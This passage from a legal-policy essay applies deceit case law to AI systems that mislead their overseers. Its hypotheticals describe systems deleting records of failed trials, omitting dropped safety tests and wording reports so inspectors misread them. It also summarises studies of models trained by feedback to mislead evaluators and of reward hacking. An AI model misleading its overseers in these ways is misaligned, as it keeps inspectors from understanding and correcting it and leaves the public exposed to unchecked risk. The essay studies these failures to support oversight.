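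The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan gave a fuller classification in *The Intent to Deceive* (1977). They distinguished contributing causally to someone's state of mind from allowing it, and applied the distinction to four effects, which gives eight kinds of deception. A tribunal can use these categories without deciding whether anyone intended to deceive. The examples here come from the panel's dispute.

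| Effect on the inspector | The system contributes to it | The system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | It reports that all the trials finished | It stays silent while the developer says so |
| Keeps a false belief | It confirms what the developer said | It does not correct the inspector's mistake |
| Loses a true belief | It issues wrong "corrections" to accurate figures | It stays silent while the developer casts doubt on those figures |
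| Fails to gain a true belief | It deletes the record of the unfinished trials | It does not mention that record |

The bare rule clearly covers an output that gives the inspector a new false belief. It probably also covers one that sustains an existing false belief, if "causes to believe" can include causing someone to keep believing. It does not cover an output that only makes the inspector stop believing the truth or keeps them from learning it, because the inspector may end up with no opinion. A system that made its test records so confusing that inspectors gave up would not break the bare rule. The Beijing statement's word "misunderstand" might cover such a system, although confusion is not quite the same as misunderstanding.

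Strengthening a false belief has no row of its own because Chisholm and Feehan's scheme treats a belief as either present or absent. Strengthening could still matter a great deal. An inspector whose confidence rises from 85% to 95% might no longer ask for the raw logs, and so might keep a false belief that checking them would have corrected. To find that the output caused this under a but-for test, a tribunal would need evidence that the inspector would otherwise have checked the logs and dropped the belief.

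The drafter has a real choice in the right-hand column. Deceit generally excludes omissions unless the speaker had a duty to disclose the fact, as insurance applicants do. An AI system whose main job is to report on its own tests is arguably in a similar position, but something would have to impose that duty. The bare rule refers to an output, and silence is not usually an output.

### Assumptions that nobody put into words

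The chair may never have consciously thought that all 200 trials finished. Readers of a report take a great deal for granted, and English judges have disagreed about whether a claimant in deceit can rely on an unconscious assumption. The Privy Council addressed the question in *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) v Ivanishvili*.

Bidzina Ivanishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia, was a client of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. On the bank's advice, he moved more than $750 million into two life insurance policies issued by its Bermuda subsidiary in 2011 and 2012. The policies worked much like investment funds. His relationship manager, Patrice Lescaudron, proposed them at meetings in Tbilisi, then stole from the accounts, used them to hide other clients' losses and took secret commissions. Ivanishvili discovered the fraud in 2015, and a Swiss court convicted Lescaudron in 2018.

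Lescaudron never said that he was honest. The trial judge found that he had implied it by recommending the policies, and that this implication had induced the investments. But Ivanishvili gave no evidence that he had been aware of any such implication, so the Bermuda Court of Appeal rejected the deceit claim.

According to the Privy Council, to deceive someone involves five things:

1. the speaker makes a representation of fact or law;
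2. the representation is false;
3. the speaker does not believe it to be true;
4. the speaker intends the listener to believe it;
5. the representation causes the listener to believe that it is true.

Under a belief-induction rule, deception requires only a false representation and a belief caused by it, regardless of what the speaker believes or intends.

The judgment also divides reliance into two stages. In "reliance in belief", the representation causes the listener to hold a false belief. In "reliance in action", the listener acts on that belief and suffers a loss. The bare rule requires only reliance in belief, so an approval or a signature is useful evidence, but the tribunal need not find one.

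A false claim can also lead to a payment without any official believing it. Denmark's tax authority lost a lawsuit in England over refunds that a largely automated system had paid out. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses claim by Danish tax authority* attributes the result to the fact that no official had accepted the refund claims as true. The authority's appeal is due in March 2027, according to Mondaq's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*.

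The supposed requirement of awareness came from a line of High Court decisions that began in 2010. In *Leeds City Council v Barclays Bank* (2021), councils that had borrowed from Barclays argued that the bank had implied that the LIBOR interest rates behind their loans were set honestly. Mrs Justice Cockerill struck out the claims because the councils had not alleged that they were aware of any such representation. In her view, a representation could not logically have induced anything if the claimant had not understood it. Another judge declined to follow her that same year in a case about Volkswagen's emissions software.

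Cockerill's approach was hard to reconcile with a case that Pert describes in *Deceit, awareness and the Ivanishvili decision*, in which a Mr Ray ordered a restaurant meal and left without paying. By ordering, he implied that he would pay, but waiters don't stop to think about that. Cockerill suggested that the waiter had a "quasi-automatic understanding", but conceded that the line between this and an assumption might be very thin.

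The Privy Council held that the waiter's belief was an assumption, and that assumptions count. Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, compared two taxi drivers who each pick up a passenger planning to run off without paying. Watson stops without thinking about it. Holmes consciously reasons that someone who hails a taxi is claiming to be able and willing to pay. The passenger has fooled them both, and it would be odd if only Holmes could sue. A court would also struggle to tell which kind of driver it was dealing with.

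A person can be deceived by conduct they do not know about. In *Gordon v Selico* (1986), the seller of a flat covered up dry rot so that the buyer would not see it. The cover-up changed what the buyer saw, and it worked because the buyer did not know about it. By contrast, a listener has no claim if a pneumatic drill drowns out a false statement, because the statement changes nothing for the listener. Lord Leggatt took that example from Cockerill's judgment and added Lord Toulson's remark in *Zurich v Hayward* that such a statement is like "an arrow which misses the target".

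This fits AI oversight fairly well. A report that no inspector opens is like the statement nobody heard, unless someone learns its contents another way. A system that deletes failed trials from a log is closer to the seller of the flat. An inspector who reads the clean log believes that nothing failed, without knowing that the system made any representation.

### Natural and independent assumptions

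Only some of a reader's false assumptions count as caused by the output. In paragraph 176, the Privy Council separates assumptions that a defendant's words or conduct would naturally prompt from those that a claimant reaches independently. A reader who sees "no successful self-copying in 200 trials" would naturally assume that 200 trials finished. A further assumption that another agency has inspected the developer's computers would presumably be the reader's own idea.

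Causation is harder to judge when trust is long-standing. Lescaudron had managed Ivanishvili's money since 2006, so Ivanishvili may well have assumed Lescaudron was honest long before the meetings in Tbilisi. In that case the recommendation would at most have sustained an existing assumption. The Privy Council did not have to decide this question, because nobody challenged the trial judge's finding that the implied representations had induced the investments.

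The restaurant example suggests distinguishing a person's own general assumptions from the specific beliefs an output causes. The waiter already assumed that customers generally pay, but he formed a belief about this customer only because of the order. An inspector may likewise assume that safety reports are generally complete, and then form a belief about specific trials because of a particular report. This distinction works less well for a claim such as "the system is honest", which an inspector may have believed in exactly that form for years.

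The Privy Council also rejected the argument that deceit would cover non-disclosure if claimants did not have to be aware of the representation. Deceit and non-disclosure differ in whether the defendant did something to cause the false belief or merely failed to correct one the claimant held independently. In Chisholm and Feehan's terms, covering up the rot in *Gordon v Selico* contributed to the buyer's failure to learn the truth. A seller who knew about the rot and left it alone would only have allowed that failure.

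Mr Ray's case shows how a true representation can become false. He meant to pay when he ordered, but changed his mind after the main course. The House of Lords, by three votes to two, treated his conduct as a continuing representation that he would pay, and this representation kept the waiter from taking precautions. A system could mislead an overseer in the same way if it correctly reports that its monitoring is on but doesn't report when the monitoring later stops.

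Ivanishvili still lost on deceit because he brought that claim after Georgia's three-year time limit, but his award for breach of contract largely survived. Linklaters explains that Privy Council decisions do not generally bind English courts but are highly influential. The 2026 diesel litigation seems unlikely to test this decision. Cockerill, by then an appeal judge, heard that case too, but the main question was what the emissions rules meant. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) described the next trial, then listed for October, as covering only compensation for breach of contract and statutory duty.

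### What dishonesty does in the law of deceit

A drafter could borrow the Privy Council's account of belief almost unchanged. One of its reasons for rejecting the awareness requirement, that it would be a charter for fraudsters, is irrelevant when nobody has to prove fraud. But its other reasons concern how people think and what courts can find out about their thoughts, so they apply equally to an inspector who reads an honest but mistaken report.

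The rules on causation are harder to borrow, because the defendant's dishonesty is what makes it fair to apply them broadly. The directors in *Edgington* knew what the money was for, so they could hardly complain when the court held them liable even though their statement was only one of several causes. An accurate status message from an AI system may also be one of several causes of an inspector's false belief. If every such contribution counted, a large share of ordinary outputs would count as deceptive.

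Dishonesty also helps to prove causation. In the High Court's *Candy Ventures v Aaqua* (2025), an investment firm sued a technology start-up and its founder, Robert Bonnier, for fraud. Bonnier had told the firm that Apple and the luxury group LVMH were going to invest. He argued that the firm had relied on its own analysis rather than his sales pitches. *Candy Ventures SARL v Aaqua BV & Ors* (Butcher, 2026) quotes the trial judge's answer that the only explanation for such determined lying was a wish to secure the investment. The judge repeated an earlier court's question about a speaker who claims not to have wanted anyone to act on a false statement: "why did he lie?" He also found that the firm would not have invested without the lies.

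A tribunal cannot infer from a counting error that the figure affected the inspector, so it would need other evidence. A person who lies about a figure probably expects it to matter to someone, but a software fault can corrupt an important figure as easily as a trivial one.

Even the word "representation" depends partly on the speaker. The Privy Council defines it as words or conduct "calculated to cause another person to believe a proposition". If "calculated" means intended, a rule that doesn't require intent needs a different definition of "representation". If it means likely, as it sometimes does in legal usage, the definition largely repeats the test for natural assumptions.

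Contract law may be a better source, because a contract claim doesn't normally require dishonesty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal holds fraudsters' intervention broke chain of causation* describes a 2026 case between a buyer and a seller. The court assumed that the seller had breached a confidentiality clause, but held that outside fraudsters had broken the chain of causation between the breach and the buyer's loss. A tribunal might similarly excuse a system if an employee had falsified its accurate report before the inspector saw it. But that would deal only with interference by other people, and many false beliefs arise when an inspector reads exactly what the system wrote.

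Suppose a system reports "all safety tests passed". The statement is true, but the developer had removed the self-copying test from the set a week earlier. An inspector who knows the old set assumes that the system passed that test. The assumption is fairly natural, and the inspector would not have made it without the report. A claim in the tort of deceit would fail at once if the system's operators had acted honestly. Under a belief-induction rule, the tribunal could excuse the system only by attributing the assumption to the inspector rather than to the report.

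Suppose another system writes the same sentence to the same inspector because its training rewarded vague summaries that reassure people. The inspector forms the same belief for the same reasons. A tribunal that looks only at what caused the belief has to treat the two systems alike, so any reading of "naturally" that excuses one also excuses the other.

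## When the overseer misreads an accurate output

An overseer can also form a false belief by misreading an accurate output. A rule based only on whether the output caused the false belief treats this case the same as a misleading output, because in both cases the overseer would not have held the belief without the output. A tribunal would probably want to distinguish the two, and could sensibly do so by considering who could most easily have prevented the mistake, which depends on the kind of mistake.

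### Four kinds of misreading

A plain slip occurs when a reader gets clear words wrong, for example by reading "14 failures" as "4 failures". The lender in the Court of Appeal's *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* seems to have made one when he took the prospectus to mean that a mortgage would secure his loan. The reader is best placed to prevent a slip, because no writer can plan for every lapse of attention.

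An ambiguous phrase can have a true meaning and a false one. "The monitor was running during the tests" could mean that it ran throughout or only for part of the time. The writer can fix this by adding a word, but a reader who settles on one meaning may never notice the other.

A reader may also take a technical term in its everyday sense. Suppose a system reports "no significant increase in copying attempts" after an update, and the attempts more than tripled, from 2 in 200 trials to 7 in 200. If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 17% of the time, so the increase is not statistically significant by the usual 5% convention. An inspector who takes "significant" to mean "large" will wrongly believe that attempts barely rose.

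Who should prevent a misreading depends on the audience. In a 1956 judgment on BAILII, an archive of British and Irish case law, a Court of Appeal judge complained that some lawyers used "warranty" in their own sense, while everyone else took it to mean a binding promise. A report could safely use the lawyers' sense if it were written for lawyers, but not for the public. For AI oversight, the easiest solution is probably a glossary that the regulator and the developer agree on before testing starts.

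Finally, a true statement can invite a false inference. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Misrepresentations Cases*, the sale particulars for an estate named the tenants of two farms and the rents they paid, but left out that both tenants had given notice to leave. The particulars mentioned notices from other tenants, so a buyer would infer that these two were staying. A system that lists two crashed trials and omits a third invites the same kind of inference. The writer is best placed to prevent it because the reader does not know that anything is missing.

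The court released the buyer, mainly because the particulars also gave a misleading rent for a third farm. One judge accepted that the omission about the notices was accidental and thought it alone would probably have justified only compensation. The court gave the buyer no relief for a vague promise that the land could be improved at "moderate cost", because it thought he should have asked about wording that loose.

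### How people misread AI output

Experiments suggest that many misreadings are regular. If they were random, there would be little to gain from holding a system responsible for them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with the confidence that readers took from its explanations. The 301 participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, but not the probability that the model had assigned to the answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

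Steyvers and colleagues then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and measured how often the right one received the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but participants who read the standard explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached readers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the answers too much.

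A second experiment varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. The briefest versions had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, participants scored 0.54 at this with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest versions. A developer could therefore raise an inspector's confidence in a doubtful finding just by having the system write more about it.

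The participants understood expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' confidence tracked accuracy much better, although their own answers did not improve. This suggests that the developer is better placed than the reader to correct this misreading. The size of the effect may be different for inspectors, because the participants mostly lacked expertise and the researchers had chosen questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time.

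In another 2024 experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that training can make the problem worse without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people would rate highly, in two small models. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

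| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Rise in approval of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, with a reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

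The outputs became hardly any more accurate. The evaluators had not become lazy, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

These figures concern wrong outputs, so they are not direct evidence about accurate ones, but some of the techniques would work just as well in an accurate report. For example, the trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own quick tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. Making code hard to read involves no false statement. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which treats this experiment as the closest earlier result to its own, similarly notes that the difference between an answer that is sourced and one that only looks sourced shows up only when somebody checks, and that checking takes a lot of effort.

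More recently, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied how people interpret a model's written reasoning. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of two models and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then showed 80 graduates four earlier sentences and asked which one had affected the later sentence. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was correct only about 40% of the time.

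In one example, a model solving a simple arithmetic problem about a runner wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". A reader would probably trace this to the earlier sentence that gave the distance. Removing that sentence made no difference, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The reasoning text was an accurate copy of what the model had written, yet an inspector who used it to explain the model's behavior would probably be wrong. People with more education or more experience of AI did no better, so training inspectors might not help much.

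People who review AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make similar mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a hidden defect and sometimes a visible failure. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks. Some found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it, an error close to a simple slip.

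Giving reviewers more information does not reliably prevent misreadings. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a detailed log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects, and seeing the steps could also lead them to rely on the agent too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed code was correct because it had passed its tests.

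### The meaning that the reader took

English law's main answer for ambiguous statements comes from an investor's claim over a prospectus for a company that was taking over an ironworks. The prospectus gave "the present value of the turnover or output" as more than £1 million a year. According to LawTeacher's *Smith v Chadwick* (2018), this was true if it meant that the works could produce that much, but apparently false if it meant that they already did. Nobody asked the investor in court which meaning he had taken, and he lost in the House of Lords in 1884 because a claimant who relies on an ambiguous statement must show that he understood it in the false sense.

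A judge had taken the same view three years earlier in *Arkwright v Newbold*. He would not help a claimant who did not "venture to swear" that he had understood the statement in the sense that made it false.

The reason for this requirement still applies when the rule doesn't require intent, because it concerns the reader's mind rather than the speaker's. If the inspector took "the monitor was running during the tests" in its true sense, the output caused no false belief, however other readers might have understood it. The requirement is also consistent with the Privy Council's later ruling that unconscious assumptions count. The inspector must have proceeded on the false meaning, but need not have consciously compared it with the true one.

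Inspectors would give evidence about their own understanding, often after something had gone wrong, and an inspector who approved a dangerous system has an obvious motive to remember the false meaning. In deceit, the speaker has a second protection. As the New Law Journal summarised *Bush v King* (2013), the court considers whether the defendant honestly believed the statement as the defendant understood it, even if that understanding was mistaken. If the directors of the ironworks company had honestly been writing about its capacity, the investor would have lost whatever he said about his own reading. A belief-induction rule removes that protection, so the case would depend on the inspector's account.

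Areas of law that do not depend on the speaker's intention rely instead on how a reasonable or ordinary person would understand the words. In contract, *Smith v Hughes* (1871) holds people to what a reasonable person would have taken them to be agreeing to, whatever they meant. In defamation, the House of Lords held in *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964) that an ordinary reader without special knowledge would not have inferred from the newspaper's words that the claimant was guilty of fraud. American advertising law does not hold advertisers responsible for eccentric readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

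A drafter who leaves out intent should probably require both that the inspector took the false meaning, as in *Smith v Chadwick*, and that a competent inspector could have taken it. Either test alone is too loose, because the first depends on one person's memory and the second could be met when nobody was misled.

### The chance to ask again

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a different answer in *Bronston v. United States* (1973), which put the burden on the questioner. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath at his company's bankruptcy hearing. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was also true, but Bronston had held a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years.

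A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, even assuming he had meant to mislead. The perjury statute covered statements that a witness did not believe, and Bronston believed every word of his answer. The Court also thought that a competent examiner should have noticed that Bronston had answered about the company when asked about himself, and that the lawyer could have solved the problem with one more question. It also worried that honest witnesses might be afraid to testify if they were held responsible for their questioners' misunderstandings.

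At first sight, this reasoning applies even more strongly to an overseer who can question an AI system at will. The overseer can ask a follow-up question in seconds and repeat it a hundred times. The overseer can also ask several fresh copies of the system the same question and compare their answers, which a lawyer can't do with a witness.

But the Court's argument depends on the questioner having something to notice. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, says five. The Supreme Court distinguished this from Bronston's reply because "five times" answers the question and contains nothing to alert the questioner. Misleading AI output is often like the "five times" answer. An inspector who asks whether the system passed its safety tests and reads "all safety tests passed" has received a direct answer, with no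 sign that the developer had dropped a test. The confident reviewers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues could also have checked further, but nothing about the hidden defects would have prompted them to.

The reason therefore applies to a live session only when the answer is visibly incomplete or off the point. Even then, it depends on the next answer being reliable. A false reply to the next question would have exposed Bronston to a perjury charge. An AI system takes no oath, although a false second answer would fall under the belief-induction rule if the overseer believed it.

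The reason mostly fails for an overseer who receives a single written report. The Court itself distinguished testimony from fraudulent statements. The law can punish a speaker for fraud over a misleading selection of literally true facts, because the speaker usually chooses and arranges them, while lawyers and the judge largely control what comes out in court. An AI system that writes its own safety report also chooses and arranges the facts, and the overseer may have no opportunity to ask about them.

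Insurance forms fall in between, because the reader writes the questions but receives the answers all at once. In the High Court of Australia's *Guardian Assurance Company Limited v Condogianis*, a form asked whether the applicant had ever claimed on a fire insurer and, if so, when and from which company. He answered "Yes, 1917" and named the company. He had also claimed on a different insurer in 1912. On appeal, the Privy Council held in 1921 that the answer was untrue, although everything he had written was accurate. The insurer did not have to prove that he meant to mislead. It could have written back to ask about other claims, but one year and one name looked like a complete answer.

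English law on partial statements supports the same conclusion. In *Peek v Gurney* (1873), Lord Cairns thought that silence alone could not support a claim for misrepresentation, but that a partial statement could if the omission made it false. A tribunal could apply this test to a written safety report without deciding whether anyone was dishonest, because the test compares what the report includes with what it omits.

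### Who should answer for predictable misreadings

There is a good practical case for holding the system responsible for predictable misreadings. A developer can show a draft report to a sample of inspectors, find the phrases they misunderstand, and fix the wording once for every future reader. Otherwise, each inspector would have to learn to avoid the same mistakes, and the results from Levy and colleagues suggest that some mistakes persist despite experience.

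The most serious reply is that this would encourage developers to train systems on readers' reactions, which is roughly how Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing when they were wrong. It might also produce long, carefully qualified reports, and length alone raises readers' confidence. The risk depends largely on what the training rewards. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct, and when those models were wrong, they misled people far less often. A developer could similarly question test readers about the facts and compare their answers with the logs, instead of asking whether they found the report clear. The system might still learn to be clear only about the facts the questions cover.

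One argument for holding overseers responsible when they misread an accurate output is that they are professionals with considerable power over what they read. A regulator can prescribe a report's format, require definitions and refuse approval until it understands the report. If every misreading counted against the system, a regulator could put a developer in breach by misreading an accurate report. Developers might then design their systems to report as little as possible, much as the Supreme Court feared that witnesses would stay away from court.

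However, the overseer usually does not suffer the loss. The investor in *Smith v Chadwick* had his own money at stake, so leaving him with the loss gave other investors a reason to read carefully. When an inspector misreads a safety report, the people near the dangerous system bear most of the risk. Excusing the system does not protect them, and it gives the inspector no new reason to be careful unless the inspector faces a penalty.

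Either position would be hard to justify for all four kinds of misreading. It would be better to hold the system responsible for mistakes that a substantial share of its intended readers make, and the overseer responsible for isolated slips. Suppose a developer shows the headline "no successful self-copying in 200 trials" to 40 inspectors, and 18 of them conclude that all 200 trials finished. The developer then knows that the wording misleads people, but would learn very little about the wording if one inspector read 200 as 20.

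The right response is less clear if 6 of the 40 draw the wrong conclusion. That is only 15%, but a panel of three inspectors who read independently would include at least one such reader about 39% of the time. A drafter might tolerate that for a claim about running costs, but the acceptable rate should be much lower for a claim about self-copying, where one mistaken approval could cause serious harm.

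## When the overseer had the truth available and did not use it

An overseer can hold a false belief while the correct information is in its own files. The chair of the invented inspection panel had an appendix that disclosed the 40 unfinished trials but never opened it. Other overseers have more to go on, such as a warning sign, a suspicion, or knowledge that a claim is false. Courts rarely blame a deceived person for failing to check, but they are less forgiving the more that person knew. They developed most of these rules for victims of fraud, so a developer whose system made an honest mistake could fairly object to them.

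### Means of checking

In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), an elderly solicitor, Redgrave, wanted a partner who would also buy his house. He told Hurd that the practice brought in about £300 a year. When Hurd asked for details, Redgrave produced summaries showing less than £200 a year and said another bundle of papers accounted for the rest. Hurd did not study the bundle, which showed only a few pounds' worth of business. He agreed to buy the house, but refused to complete the purchase after he found out how little the practice earned.

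The trial judge thought Hurd could not have relied on the £300 figure, because he had the papers in front of him and chose not to examine them. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Sir George Jessel held that a person who makes a false statement cannot defend it by pointing out that the other side could have discovered the truth. The speaker must show that the other side knew the facts, or clearly did not rely on the statement.

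The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which summarises American law, takes a similar approach to fraud. Under section 540, the recipient of a fraudulent statement may rely on it even if an investigation would have shown that it was false. In one illustration, a seller falsely says that some land has no mortgage on it, and the buyer may rely on this even though he could find the mortgage in the public register across the street. Section 541 makes an exception if the recipient knows that the statement is false or its falsity is obvious. For example, a buyer who looks at a one-eyed horse cannot rely on the seller's word that it is sound.

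The case of the chair's appendix falls between those of the register and the horse. Turning to the appendix took less effort than crossing a street, but a line about unfinished trials is less obvious than a missing eye. Like the chair, Hurd had the revealing papers in his hands, so the common-law approach would probably still count the chair's false belief.

One reason for this approach is that a fraudster is in no position to complain about a victim's carelessness. In *Betjemann v Betjemann* (1895), Lord Justice Rigby said that any duty to inquire was certainly not owed to the person who had concealed the fraud. This reason does not apply when an AI system has simply miscounted. American and English law both treat honest speakers differently from fraudsters. Section 552A of the Restatement denies damages for a negligent statement if the claimant was negligent in relying on it, and English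 courts can reduce damages for a claimant's carelessness when the statement was negligent, but not when it was deceitful.

*Redgrave* is harder to set aside on this ground, because Hurd never proved fraud. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim for damages in deceit for that reason, but still released him from the purchase. Jessel thought nobody should keep a benefit gained through a statement they now admit was false, even if they believed it when they made it. In AI oversight, the benefit is usually an approval, so a developer could lose an approval that rested on an honest but false report, even if the inspector had neglected the appendix. The same reasoning supports a fine much less strongly, since Redgrave lost only his bargain on this ground.

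### Notice of a problem

Treaty law has separate rules for error and fraud, and only the rule on error depends on the mistaken party's own conduct. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can invoke an error about a fact that it assumed to exist when it made the treaty and that was an essential basis of its consent. It loses this right if its own conduct contributed to the error, or if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible error. Article 49 allows a state to invoke fraud if another negotiating state's fraudulent conduct induced it to conclude the treaty, with no exception for a state that was careless or had a warning.

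Suppose a state agrees to relax a limit on its neighbour's AI development because the neighbour reports that a certain system cannot copy itself. The report's summary mentions an unexplained gap in the tests, and the claim turns out to be wrong. The gap would probably prevent the first state from pleading error if the neighbour was honest, but it would not prevent a plea of fraud if the neighbour had faked the results.

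The exceptions in Article 48 come largely from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). In 1904 Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then controlled Cambodia, agreed that part of their border would follow a watershed. French officers mapped the border at Siam's request. Their map put the temple on the Cambodian side, although Thailand later argued that the true watershed left it in Siam. The Siamese government received the map in 1908, asked for 15 more copies and did not object. When Cambodia sued, Thailand argued that any acceptance of the map rested on a mistaken belief that its line followed the watershed.

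The Court ruled for Cambodia by nine votes to three, mainly because Siam had accepted the map through decades of conduct and silence. It rejected the plea of error because a party cannot rely on an error it contributed to, could have avoided, or had notice of. The map plainly showed the temple in Cambodia, and some of the Siamese officials who saw it were responsible for the border.

Siam and Hurd both failed to check papers they received, but only Hurd escaped the consequences. An AI inspector resembles Siam in some respects, because checking is the inspector's job and the inspector often lets the other side prepare the document. Siam, though, had about 50 years to raise the problem. An inspector with two weeks before a decision has much less opportunity, so *Preah Vihear* is weaker authority against a hurried regulator than it first appears.

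When the International Law Commission drafted Article 48, it left out the Court's reference to an error that a party "could have avoided" because it thought those words would leave very little room for a plea of error. The same words would leave very little room to apply a belief-induction rule, because an overseer could avoid almost any false belief about an AI system by running enough tests. An exception for notice is narrower, since it applies only when something pointed to the problem.

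A tribunal could still interpret notice too broadly. Developers routinely warn that AI output may contain mistakes, so if a general warning were enough, the exception would cover nearly every case. Notice should require evidence of a problem with the particular claim, such as a results file with only 160 scores for 200 trials, rather than a general label advising users to check important information.

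### Suspicion

Lord Clarke's judgment in *Hayward v Zurich Insurance Company plc* (2016) concerned an insurer that suspected a claimant of lying but paid him anyway. Colin Hayward hurt his back at work in 1998. His employer admitted 80% of the responsibility, and he claimed £419,316.59. The employer's insurer, Zurich, obtained secret video of him in 1999, and the defence stated in writing in 2001 that he had exaggerated his condition for financial gain. But Zurich's medical expert was reluctant to say clearly that Hayward was faking. In October 2003, shortly before the trial to decide the amount, Zurich settled for £134,973.11.

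In 2005 Hayward's next-door neighbours told the employer that he had seemed fully recovered at least a year before the settlement. Zurich sued him in 2009. The trial judge found that Hayward had knowingly misrepresented his condition since October 1999, and later valued his claim at £14,720. The judge also found that Zurich's solicitor and claims manager had not believed Hayward, but had paid because they thought a court might believe him.

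The Court of Appeal let Hayward keep the settlement because it thought a person who wants to undo an agreement over a false statement must have believed the statement to some degree. The UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a claimant in deceit need not prove belief, as long as the false statement was a material cause of what they did. Disbelief is still relevant, because a person who thinks a statement is false is more likely to have acted for some other reason. But suspicion is different from knowledge, and Clarke accepted Zurich's argument that a doubtful victim should not be worse off than a gullible one. He also noted that Zurich had investigated as far as it reasonably could.

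Some rough arithmetic shows how a statement can influence someone who does not believe it. Suppose the court would have awarded either the full claim or the true value, and ignore legal costs. The settlement then corresponds to this chance of a full award:

(£134,973 − £14,720) ÷ (£419,317 − £14,720) ≈ 30%

Zurich did not know the true value, and a court could have chosen a figure in between, so this is not how it calculated its offer. But an insurer that thought Hayward had a 70% chance of failing could sensibly have paid the same amount.

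The Privy Council nevertheless listed belief as an element of deceit in Ivanishvili's case in 2025. The two results are easy to reconcile. Lord Toulson, who agreed with Clarke, said that a lie typically works only if the victim believes it, but that someone settling a lawsuit also has to consider what the judge will believe. Ivanishvili made an ordinary investment and had no such third person to consider. The wording is much harder to reconcile, because the Privy Council requires belief in every case, while Clarke said that it is not a separate requirement.

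A belief-induction rule would have to follow the Privy Council on this point, and Zurich would probably have lost under such a rule. Zurich's staff correctly believed that a court might accept Hayward's story. Ward and colleagues' test of acceptance doesn't help Zurich either, because it would presumably have offered far more if it had seen that Hayward really was disabled. At most, Zurich had a false belief about how much he was exaggerating.

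The panel's third member, who doubted the figures but signed, could be in a similar position. Suppose the panel can legally refuse approval only on evidence that would survive an appeal. The member thinks the report is probably wrong but has no proof, and signs because an appeal court would accept it. The report has influenced the decision without deceiving the member. A drafter could extend the rule to cover this, but the main reason for doing so in Zurich's case was to stop Hayward from keeping money he had obtained by fraud. If the report is an honest mistake, giving the doubtful member the power to demand better evidence would make more sense.

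### Knowledge, and a clerk in Denmark

Someone who actually knew that a statement was false normally cannot win a claim based on it. Zurich conceded this, although Clarke left open a possible exception for an insurer that knows a road accident was staged but fears that a court will believe the claimant. A belief-induction rule needs no special provision for knowledge, because an overseer who knows that a statement is false does not believe it.

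An overseer may also know that it is barely checking. Denmark withheld 27% tax from dividends, and some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, could claim it back. Between 2012 and 2015 the Danish tax authority paid 4,170 invalid refund claims worth just under DKK 12.1 billion (about £1.4 billion). The claims arose from share trading around dividend dates, much of it organised by Sanjay Shah's London firm, Solo Capital. The authority sued Shah and others in England, alleging that they had tricked it into paying. In *Skatteforvaltningen (the Danish Customs and Tax Administration) v Solo Capital Partners LLP*, Mr Justice Baker (2025) rejected all the authority's claims in which liability was disputed.

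One clerk, Sven Nielsen, processed well over 90% of the refund claims that arrived on the authority's standard form. For each one, he checked that:

- the applicant had used the right form;
- a document recorded a payment connected with a dividend;
- the figures were consistent;
- the applicant had evidence of a favourable tax status;
- any agent had a power of attorney.

He did not check whether the applicant had owned the shares or whether the company had withheld any tax from the payment. He had learned the job in the mid-1980s, and his workload had since grown enormously.

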